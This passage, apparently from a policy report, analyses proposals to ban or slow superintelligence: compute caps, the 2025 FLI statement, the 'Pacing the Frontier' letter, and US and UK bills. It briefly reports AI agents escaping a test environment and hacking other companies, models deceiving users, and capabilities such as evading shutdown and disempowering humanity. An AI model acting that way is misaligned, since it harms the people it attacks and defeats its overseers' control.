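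A member could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. He chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, and members would need to respond before that country was ready. MIRI's agreement requires a year's notice. The case for the shorter period would be weaker if inspectors were tracking chips worldwide, since members would then see a competitor's build-up much sooner.

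The five-year limit carries a larger risk, because a government that wanted the cap to end could refuse every proposal and wait. Algorithms might be 243 times as efficient after five years, so a training run of Grok 4's size would achieve what would have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP when the cap began. Finke would prefer to raise the cap in small steps, but his plan doesn't require any if the talks fail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, also had a fixed term. The two countries extended it once, Russia later suspended its participation, and it has now expired.

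MIRI's agreement has the opposite weakness. The United States and China would both have to agree to raise the cap, so either could keep it in place for decades after the other had concluded that the danger had passed. The other country could escape the cap only by withdrawing from the agreement, which would mean giving up nearly all its AI chips.

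## The 2025 public statement on superintelligence and who signed it

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

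### What the sentence asks for

The prohibition would end only if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and most people also wanted it.

The first condition is demanding because scientists would have to agree, based on theory and tests on weaker models, before anyone built the system. FLI's press release for the launch, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed. He said researchers must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which nobody can do yet.

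The statement sets no test for either condition. It doesn't specify which scientists count, how large a majority makes a consensus, or whether buy-in from one country's public would be enough. It proposes no compute limit, treaty text or verifying body, and names no government that should act. It also doesn't specify that the prohibition should be international, although Miotti cites it as evidence of momentum towards an international ban.

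FLI had a different aim, stated in a short preamble, of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when people know it and know that everyone else knows it. A politician who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, and a list that includes admirals and Nobel laureates could reduce that fear. The omissions help because every extra detail would give somebody a reason not to sign.

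The 2025 statement can be read in different ways. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at two thirds of these tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the second definition. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the request as a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which is broader than the statement's wording and closer to the research restrictions in MIRI's agreement.

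### Who signed

The number of signatories depends on the date and on whether the public is included. On launch day, Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial* reported more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities, while Fortune (2025) reported a list of more than 1,000. Members of the public then added their names online. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety later gave a total of over 50,000, and an FLI newsletter gave almost 65,000. The counter on the statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's petition with the same text.

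The highest signatory count comes from Foster (2026), *Superintelligent AI*, a speech to the House of Lords on 29 January. Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, cited more than 100,000 members of civil society and 800 prominent figures, who would make up less than 1% of the total.

The prominent signatories are unusually far apart politically. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the inclusion of Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters, at a time when his White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI.

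Religious signatories include the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The scientists include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign behind the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, also signed. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did too, which put them at odds with their employers' plans.

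Most of the officials whom FLI highlights had already left the jobs in which they could have acted on superintelligence. FLI's announcements name no serving head of government. Mary Robinson was President of Ireland, a largely ceremonial office, until 1997, and all seven members of Congress in FLI's newsletter are former members. Several British and European parliamentarians also signed, and ControlAI collects lawmakers' support in a separate campaign.

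The signatories also disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio described what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue it. If scientists agreed that it was safe, Russell might want to lift the prohibition and Harari might not. Finke expects a coalition of governments to have the same problem with a compute cap.

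### What the poll can tell us about a ban

FLI released a national US poll alongside the statement. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo, which the press release calls "unregulated development", while 73% wanted robust regulation. On superintelligence, 64% thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The press release doesn't give the sample size or question wording, so readers can't use it to calculate the margin of error or check how the pollsters explained superintelligence to respondents.

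These percentages measure different things. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5% from 100. But that 95% would include people who want stricter rules for chatbots but don't object to superintelligence, and people with no opinion. The 64% figure, 31 points lower, is much closer to what the statement asks for.

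Even the 64% may overstate support for a ban. Someone can agree just because they think safety should come before construction, which few people would dispute. Support could well be lower if respondents were asked whether the United States should stop even if China might continue, or even if stopping would delay new medicines, though the FLI figures don't show how much lower.

Small changes in wording also matter. Fortune reported that the 64% want no superintelligence until it is "provably" safe and controllable. Many developers think such proof is out of reach, so a ban that required it might never end. Scientific agreement is a weaker requirement, and a respondent could reasonably support only one of the two.

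Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "we did". The poll covered only Americans. It also provides little evidence about the statement's second condition, because the 64% who want to wait for scientific agreement might or might not welcome superintelligence once scientists agreed.

### Objections to the statement

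Some critics think a ban can't work. In *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, a post on a Spanish technology blog, Alvy (2025) compared it to banning the rain in Galicia, one of the wettest parts of Spain. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because particular companies with very large data centres would build superintelligence. Miotti answers that the United States and its allies should make agreements with other countries and enforce them through deterrence and their control over the chip supply. This is a serious reply, but the statement itself doesn't include it, and Scher and Thiergart found that inspectors still have no reliable way to find every hidden data centre.

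Another objection is that a ban would deprive people of useful technology. Tegmark told the news agency AFP that one can support more powerful AI tools, for example to cure cancer, and still oppose superintelligence. This is convincing for a system that only reads medical scans, but less so for general models, which can help with both medicine and AI research. The statement doesn't specify at what point development of such a model would have to stop.

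Castanet's report also raised the question of whether warnings about superintelligence feed the hype around AI. Such warnings might benefit AI companies by making their products sound valuable. The FLI preamble partly answers this concern by noting that superintelligence is the companies' own stated goal. A month before the launch, Sam Altman had said that it might be reached within five years. Tegmark thinks building such a system is unacceptable whether it takes two years or fifteen.

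### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

FLI had made a more specific request in March 2023, when it circulated a letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Silicon Valley ignored it. Unlike the 2025 statement, the letter set a recognisable threshold and a minimum period. But the threshold was the best model of the time, so every leading developer would have had to change its plans immediately. The 2025 statement avoids this by objecting only to a system that nobody has built.

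The next major text, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published by employees of the leading AI companies on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, had 867 names. The other 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. By 4 August the total was above 1,300, according to *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), a US congressman's endorsement of the letter.

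The employees wrote that their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

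They asked a government because they thought no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down falls behind if its rivals keep racing, and one that keeps racing gets ahead if its rivals slow down, so each has a reason to race even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Foster told the Lords that the head of Google DeepMind had said much the same in January, when he offered to support a halt if every other company and country agreed.

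The timing probably also helped. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious and referred to a need that might arise "at some point in the future". By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

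The letter's signers, like those of FLI's statement, want different things. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that he opposed stopping and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligences. Another, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the letter existed but thought it far too mild. He complained that it opened with the benefits of AI, and said engineers who thought a bridge might collapse wouldn't begin by praising the commute. He would have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi agreed with Soares's version but replied that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

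Readers of the blog disagreed about whether such letters achieve anything. One compared the signatories to the physicists who built nuclear weapons but had little influence when they opposed them. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said credible public signals give them political cover to act. Both could be right, since cover only helps officials who already want to act.

In October 2026 more than 60 online video creators launched another campaign, Team Human, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *AISN #83*. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* invites supporters to sign a sentence calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". This demand is weaker than the one in FLI's statement but makes it clearer that countries would have to act together.

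| Text | Request | Addressed to | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | developers, then governments | at least six months |
| October 2025 statement | prohibit superintelligence | nobody in particular | until both conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | develop tools for slowing AI | US government | no slowdown requested yet |
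| Team Human, October 2026 | slow AI worldwide | nobody in particular | none given |

### Is slowing down enough?

"Pacing" soon had two meanings. In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety writer Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. In this sense, AI could keep improving at its present speed. Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He added that progress would "still seem fast".

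Miotti rejects both versions. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published the same month, he wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because companies would still build superintelligence, only later. His underlying reason, given in June in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, is that he sees no technical solution for controlling AI much more capable than people, and thinks AI is improving far faster than research into controlling it.

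His conclusion is too strong. A delay is worth a lot if researchers can use it to solve the problem, and ControlAI's own *A Narrow Path* proposed a 20-year ban partly to give them time. The disagreement is over how much time they need and what happens if they haven't finished. In that case, developers would have to wait under a prohibition, but under pacing they may continue at a slower speed unless another rule stops them.

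Amodei proposed such rules on 30 November in a second essay. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and would let the government block models that independent testers found unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

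The waiting period alone would not delay AI development much. Even a company that lost the full 90 days with each of five successive models would be delayed by only about 15 months in total. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The safety thresholds could cause much longer delays, but only if tests can show when a model is dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies possible paths for AI, argue that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

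Amodei still considers a pause or ban "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not do so safely. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would back it up in Washington. He said the only federal bill the company had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

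In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the most direct answer to Amodei's concern about authoritarian states. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

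This plan also has a risk. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind. If so, the pause would probably have to end, or China would have to join it, long before diplomats agreed on a final text.

FLI has not treated pacing as a rival to its own request. When leaders called for pacing and coordination at the UN in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. Pacing and a ban would require many of the same solutions, because a government can't enforce either without knowing who has the chips and what they are doing with them.

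## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom

In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence in their own countries and direct their governments to seek an international ban. The American bill would also freeze the training of large AI models. Neither government supports its country's bill.

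### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* treated the announcement as the formal introduction, but Sanders' office called the legislation "forthcoming" in its press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

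The definition of superintelligence became narrower in those three weeks. At first, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day they published that summary, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the bill might well have banned Astra under that definition.

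By 23 September the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors' second press release, which is preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The ban would be permanent and would apply to owning or funding superintelligence as well as building it, according to a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. It would also apply to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised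 cyberattacks.

Today's models sometimes deceive users, so the list, read literally, would ban many of them. The sponsors expect a new federal department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This suggests that a developer could fix a model instead of destroying it, although developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying.

### The freeze at 10^25 operations

The bill would also stop work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A system generally counts as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both kinds avoids the loophole in Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft, which counted only 32-bit floating-point operations.

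The American threshold is ten times the cap in MIRI's agreement. Both the earlier example run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's could go ahead. The 16,384 H100s in the example run, working at 40% of their top speed, would take about 18 days to reach the threshold.

However, the freeze is stricter than MIRI's agreement for existing models. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the freeze, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is about four times over the threshold, so a hospital that had adapted it to summarise medical records could apparently keep using it but could not update it with new data. MIRI's agreement would allow further training up to 10^23 FLOP.

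The president would appoint the department's secretary, who would adjust the threshold every year. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year to keep the same level of capability under control. A secretary who disliked the law could instead raise the threshold until the law covered almost nothing. But a hostile president could not end the freeze by neglecting the department, because the freeze would last until the department was running.

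After the freeze, developers would have to submit a plan before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Wilkins compared this to a permit system in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (November 2026), and reported that companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Casar emphasised that the bill would leave other AI alone and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

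Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that MeriTalk says would force it to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. ControlAI had proposed a similar punishment in *A Narrow Path*.

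### Who supports the American bill

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was one of the original sponsors of the House bill, and Wilkins also names Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the representatives pushing it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

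Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports such bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, so he was not relying only on companies to restrain themselves.

Some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American freeze without an international agreement because Chinese companies could carry on. Casar argued that no other industry sets voluntary limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to make the rules compulsory, but not a reason for the United States to go first. Lifland argued that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious. This answers the critics better, though the United States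 would have to accept the risk that China kept going.

The bill would make it US policy to pursue an international ban, along with coordination among allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on agreements, but the bill would not prescribe the terms of a treaty. Sanders compared pursuing a ban to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

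Other members of Congress prefer much milder laws. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The act would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders that month to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

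### After the midterms

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. A committee's chair decides whether the committee will consider a bill, and most bills never get past this stage. Republicans controlled both chambers in September, and the Los Angeles Times gave the bill "long odds". Sanders was also thinking about the coming elections, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that candidates had "got to start talking about it now".

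On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers. The next day Ansari called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". But Republicans will run the committees until the new Congress sits in January 2027. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce them under new numbers.

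Democrats will then be able to schedule hearings and votes. They might not do so for this bill, as Wilkins notes that nobody yet knows whether the party's moderates will support it. Most Senate bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so the sponsors would probably have to win over some Republicans. Trump, who opposes this kind of regulation, could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

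### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a full draft with 42 clauses, and Sobel's text may differ from it in places.

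The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system doesn't have to be better than people at anything else, so software that could only disable the army's communications might qualify.

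Deploying or operating such a system would be an offence, as would developing one intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk. Developers could not defend an intentional project by pointing to its benefits or their own voluntary safety rules. The law would bind the Crown, so military and other government laboratories would not be exempt.

The draft goes further than ControlAI's public request, because it also regulates three kinds of *precursor*:

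- **Resources**, starting with compute. The largest suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.
- **Skills**, including hacking, dangerous manipulation of people, acquiring money and developing weapons, if an AI system can do these things without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering their training data.
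- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research. Deliberately working on this would be an offence in itself.

Unlike the American bill, the draft has no FLOP threshold, so a developer could train a model of any size as long as it followed the rules on skills and accelerants.

These rules could change ordinary work at an AI company. Asking an AI agent to spend the night choosing experiments, training small models and improving the best one would probably be a crime unless a person had approved the goals and methods before each important stage. This approval requirement is clearer than the ban on AIs improving AIs in *A Narrow Path*, but approval could become a formality if the agent produced plans faster than anyone could read them.

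The maximum sentence for building superintelligence or automating AI research would be life in prison, compared with 20 years in the American bill. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore be fined up to £1 billion, plus almost £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. A court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, code and hardware, and normally have them destroyed.

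Hiding information from officials would carry only two years in prison, so someone who expected a life sentence might hide it anyway. Prosecutors could perhaps use the existing offence of perverting the course of justice, which also carries a maximum sentence of life. The draft also contains a few minor errors, such as a wrong subsection number in the clause on fines for ignoring the required precautions. Parliament could easily correct these if it ever examined the bill in detail.

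The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would enforce the law. Inspectors could make challenge inspections and test a company's models without letting the company watch. If a model's dangerous skill approached a level that threatened national security, the minister could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had obeyed every rule.

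The offences would not apply to activities entirely outside the United Kingdom, so an American company training a model in Texas with American staff would be unaffected. But if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the British staff could be liable wherever the chips were. Companies could respond by moving that work abroad, which is one reason ControlAI presents a national ban as a first step towards an international one.

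The draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek an agreement for a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. The Home Secretary would have to arrange at least two ministerial meetings a year and report to Parliament on the negotiations. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating objectives.

### Why the government's refusal matters

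Sobel belongs to the governing party, but the bill is not government policy. He had complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had not introduced a promised bill on advanced AI. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

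Any MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. These bills rarely become law because parliamentary time is short, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government controls most of the House of Commons timetable and normally leaves 13 Fridays in each session for private members' bills. MPs who win places in a ballot get priority on those days. If time runs out before a debate, a single MP can usually stop a bill from advancing by calling "object", and government whips often do so. Bills unfinished at the end of the session normally lapse.

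Some private members' bills have nevertheless led to major social change in Britain, including the one that became the Abortion Act 1967. The government was officially neutral on that bill but gave MPs extra time to finish it. An earlier bill to regulate AI, introduced by Lord Holmes, lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he introduced it again, as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records. It has not become law.

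Sobel's bill has had only its first reading, which is its formal introduction. MPs do not debate a bill's main principles until the second reading. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often introduce such bills to raise awareness of an issue. Sobel hopes to make the government confront the threat, and wants AI safety to be part of the British presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also cites a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Supporting that call does not commit them to any clause in the bill, including life sentences for automating AI research.

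### Could a court apply the definitions?

| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities |
| Limits that apply earlier | freeze at 10^25 operations, and a ban on precursor characteristics | ban on automating AI research, and precautions against dangerous skills |
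| Maximum prison sentence | 20 years | life |
| Maximum company penalty | dissolution | £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines and confiscation |

The first part of the American definition requires a comparison with people, so someone would have to decide which people. A model might outperform the average person at law, medicine and programming and still do worse than specialists in all three. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a domain. If algebra and geometry are separate domains rather than parts of one, a model's mathematical ability counts twice. Regulators could settle these questions with a standard set of tests, but they would get results only after the developer had built the system.

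The other part, like MIRI's definition, describes something that nobody can safely test. Courts often rely on tests of what an object can do. For example, an expert may fire a gun to show that it is lethal. In a case about superintelligence, the prosecution would have to rely on predictions to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

The British definition is somewhat easier to apply because courts and ministers already deal with threats to national security. It also improves on the definition in an amendment Sobel proposed earlier. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defined superintelligence as AI that could, among other things, "upend international stability", which would be even harder to prove. But the newer wording still depends on what a system could do to the police or the army, and a company would argue that its safeguards made this impossible.

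ControlAI avoids much of this difficulty by making preparation an offence. Prosecutors would not need a finished superintelligence if they could show that a company intended to build one or recklessly ignored the risk. For example, the court would presume a substantial risk if a company substantially improved its model's ability to hack into computers on its own, which experts could measure today. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

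This makes the law usable before superintelligence exists, but also much broader. A security firm might train an AI system to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. The same skill would work on networks whose owners had not agreed, so the firm could face prosecution for facilitating superintelligence even though it only wanted to sell better security tests. The draft requires the rules on precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but the offence of deliberately improving a dangerous skill is separate from those rules.

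American prosecutors would have a further problem, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A ban on systems able to "deceive humans" would be an obvious target for such a challenge unless the bill or the department's rules defined deception precisely. The 10^25 threshold is much safer because a developer can calculate the total compute before starting and know whether it will exceed the limit. Officials could therefore enforce the parts of both bills that do not depend on a definition of superintelligence sooner than the parts that do.

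### A law cannot make a government persuasive

A legislator's bill is a proposal to the rest of the legislature and does not commit the country's government, which negotiates with other states. The day before Sanders introduced his ban, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so other governments had no reason to treat the bill as an American offer.

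If either bill became law, it would direct the government to seek an international ban. The United States might still not sponsor a treaty, because presidents of both parties have treated instructions from Congress about diplomacy as advice, on the grounds that the Constitution leaves negotiation to them. Congress could therefore override a veto and ban superintelligence at home without getting the president to promote a treaty.

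British law can place a firmer duty on ministers, even against their wishes. In September 2019 MPs took control of the Commons timetable and passed a law requiring Boris Johnson, then prime minister, to ask the European Union to delay Brexit. He sent the request unsigned, with a signed letter arguing that a delay would be a mistake. The EU agreed anyway, but it had its own reasons for wanting a delay. The United States and China would be much harder to persuade to give up superintelligence, and a British minister negotiating only because the law required it would be unlikely to persuade them.

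## What governments have said and signed instead

By late November 2026, no government was known to have proposed a halt to superintelligence or a treaty capping compute. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a republished UN News report, does, however, count 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. That autumn, dozens of governments also signed texts about the most advanced models.

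The Holy See has come closer than most states to these proposals. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis urged governments to adopt a binding treaty regulating how people develop and use AI, but he did not offer a treaty text or call for a halt. The Vatican later signed the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, a non-binding text from the February 2025 summit in Paris.

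### Washington rejects global governance but talks to Beijing

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still joined China and dozens of other countries in signing the summit's declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). It is too vague to give any international body authority over American companies, so the United States could sign it while rejecting global governance.

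The United States had been less willing to sign a year earlier. Neither it nor Britain signed the 2025 Paris declaration, though 58 countries did, including China, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025).

Trump repeated the objection to global governance at the UN on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Boston 25 News reports that he compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming. He also announced that the United States would officially call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". American officials who use that phrase may therefore mean any AI, including chatbots that a ban on superintelligence would not cover.

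The new name soon appeared in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with one executive each from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of its reported terms would stop a company from building superintelligence.

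Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. Axios reported that after he met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. MIRI's path to a halt includes a similar channel, but it also includes notice of major training runs, which is much more sensitive than discussing an incident after it has happened.

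### What China has asked for

China's main statement on the subject is its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The Chinese government wants AI to remain under human control and wants developers to test systems according to their level of risk. Unlike the Trump administration, it supports talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain.

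In July 2025 China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which favours more data centres and computing power around the world. The same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China accepts international institutions for AI more readily than the United States does, but it wants them to help spread the technology and has not proposed a limit on training.

MIRI's agreement would make China one of the two governments in charge, so other countries would no longer be shutting it out. But China would have to help deny AI chips to any developing country that refused to join, which would be awkward after years of defending such countries' right to develop AI.

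### A question that a British minister did not answer

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Ten peers spoke before the minister, and about half of them favoured a moratorium or prohibition (Hansard, 2026).

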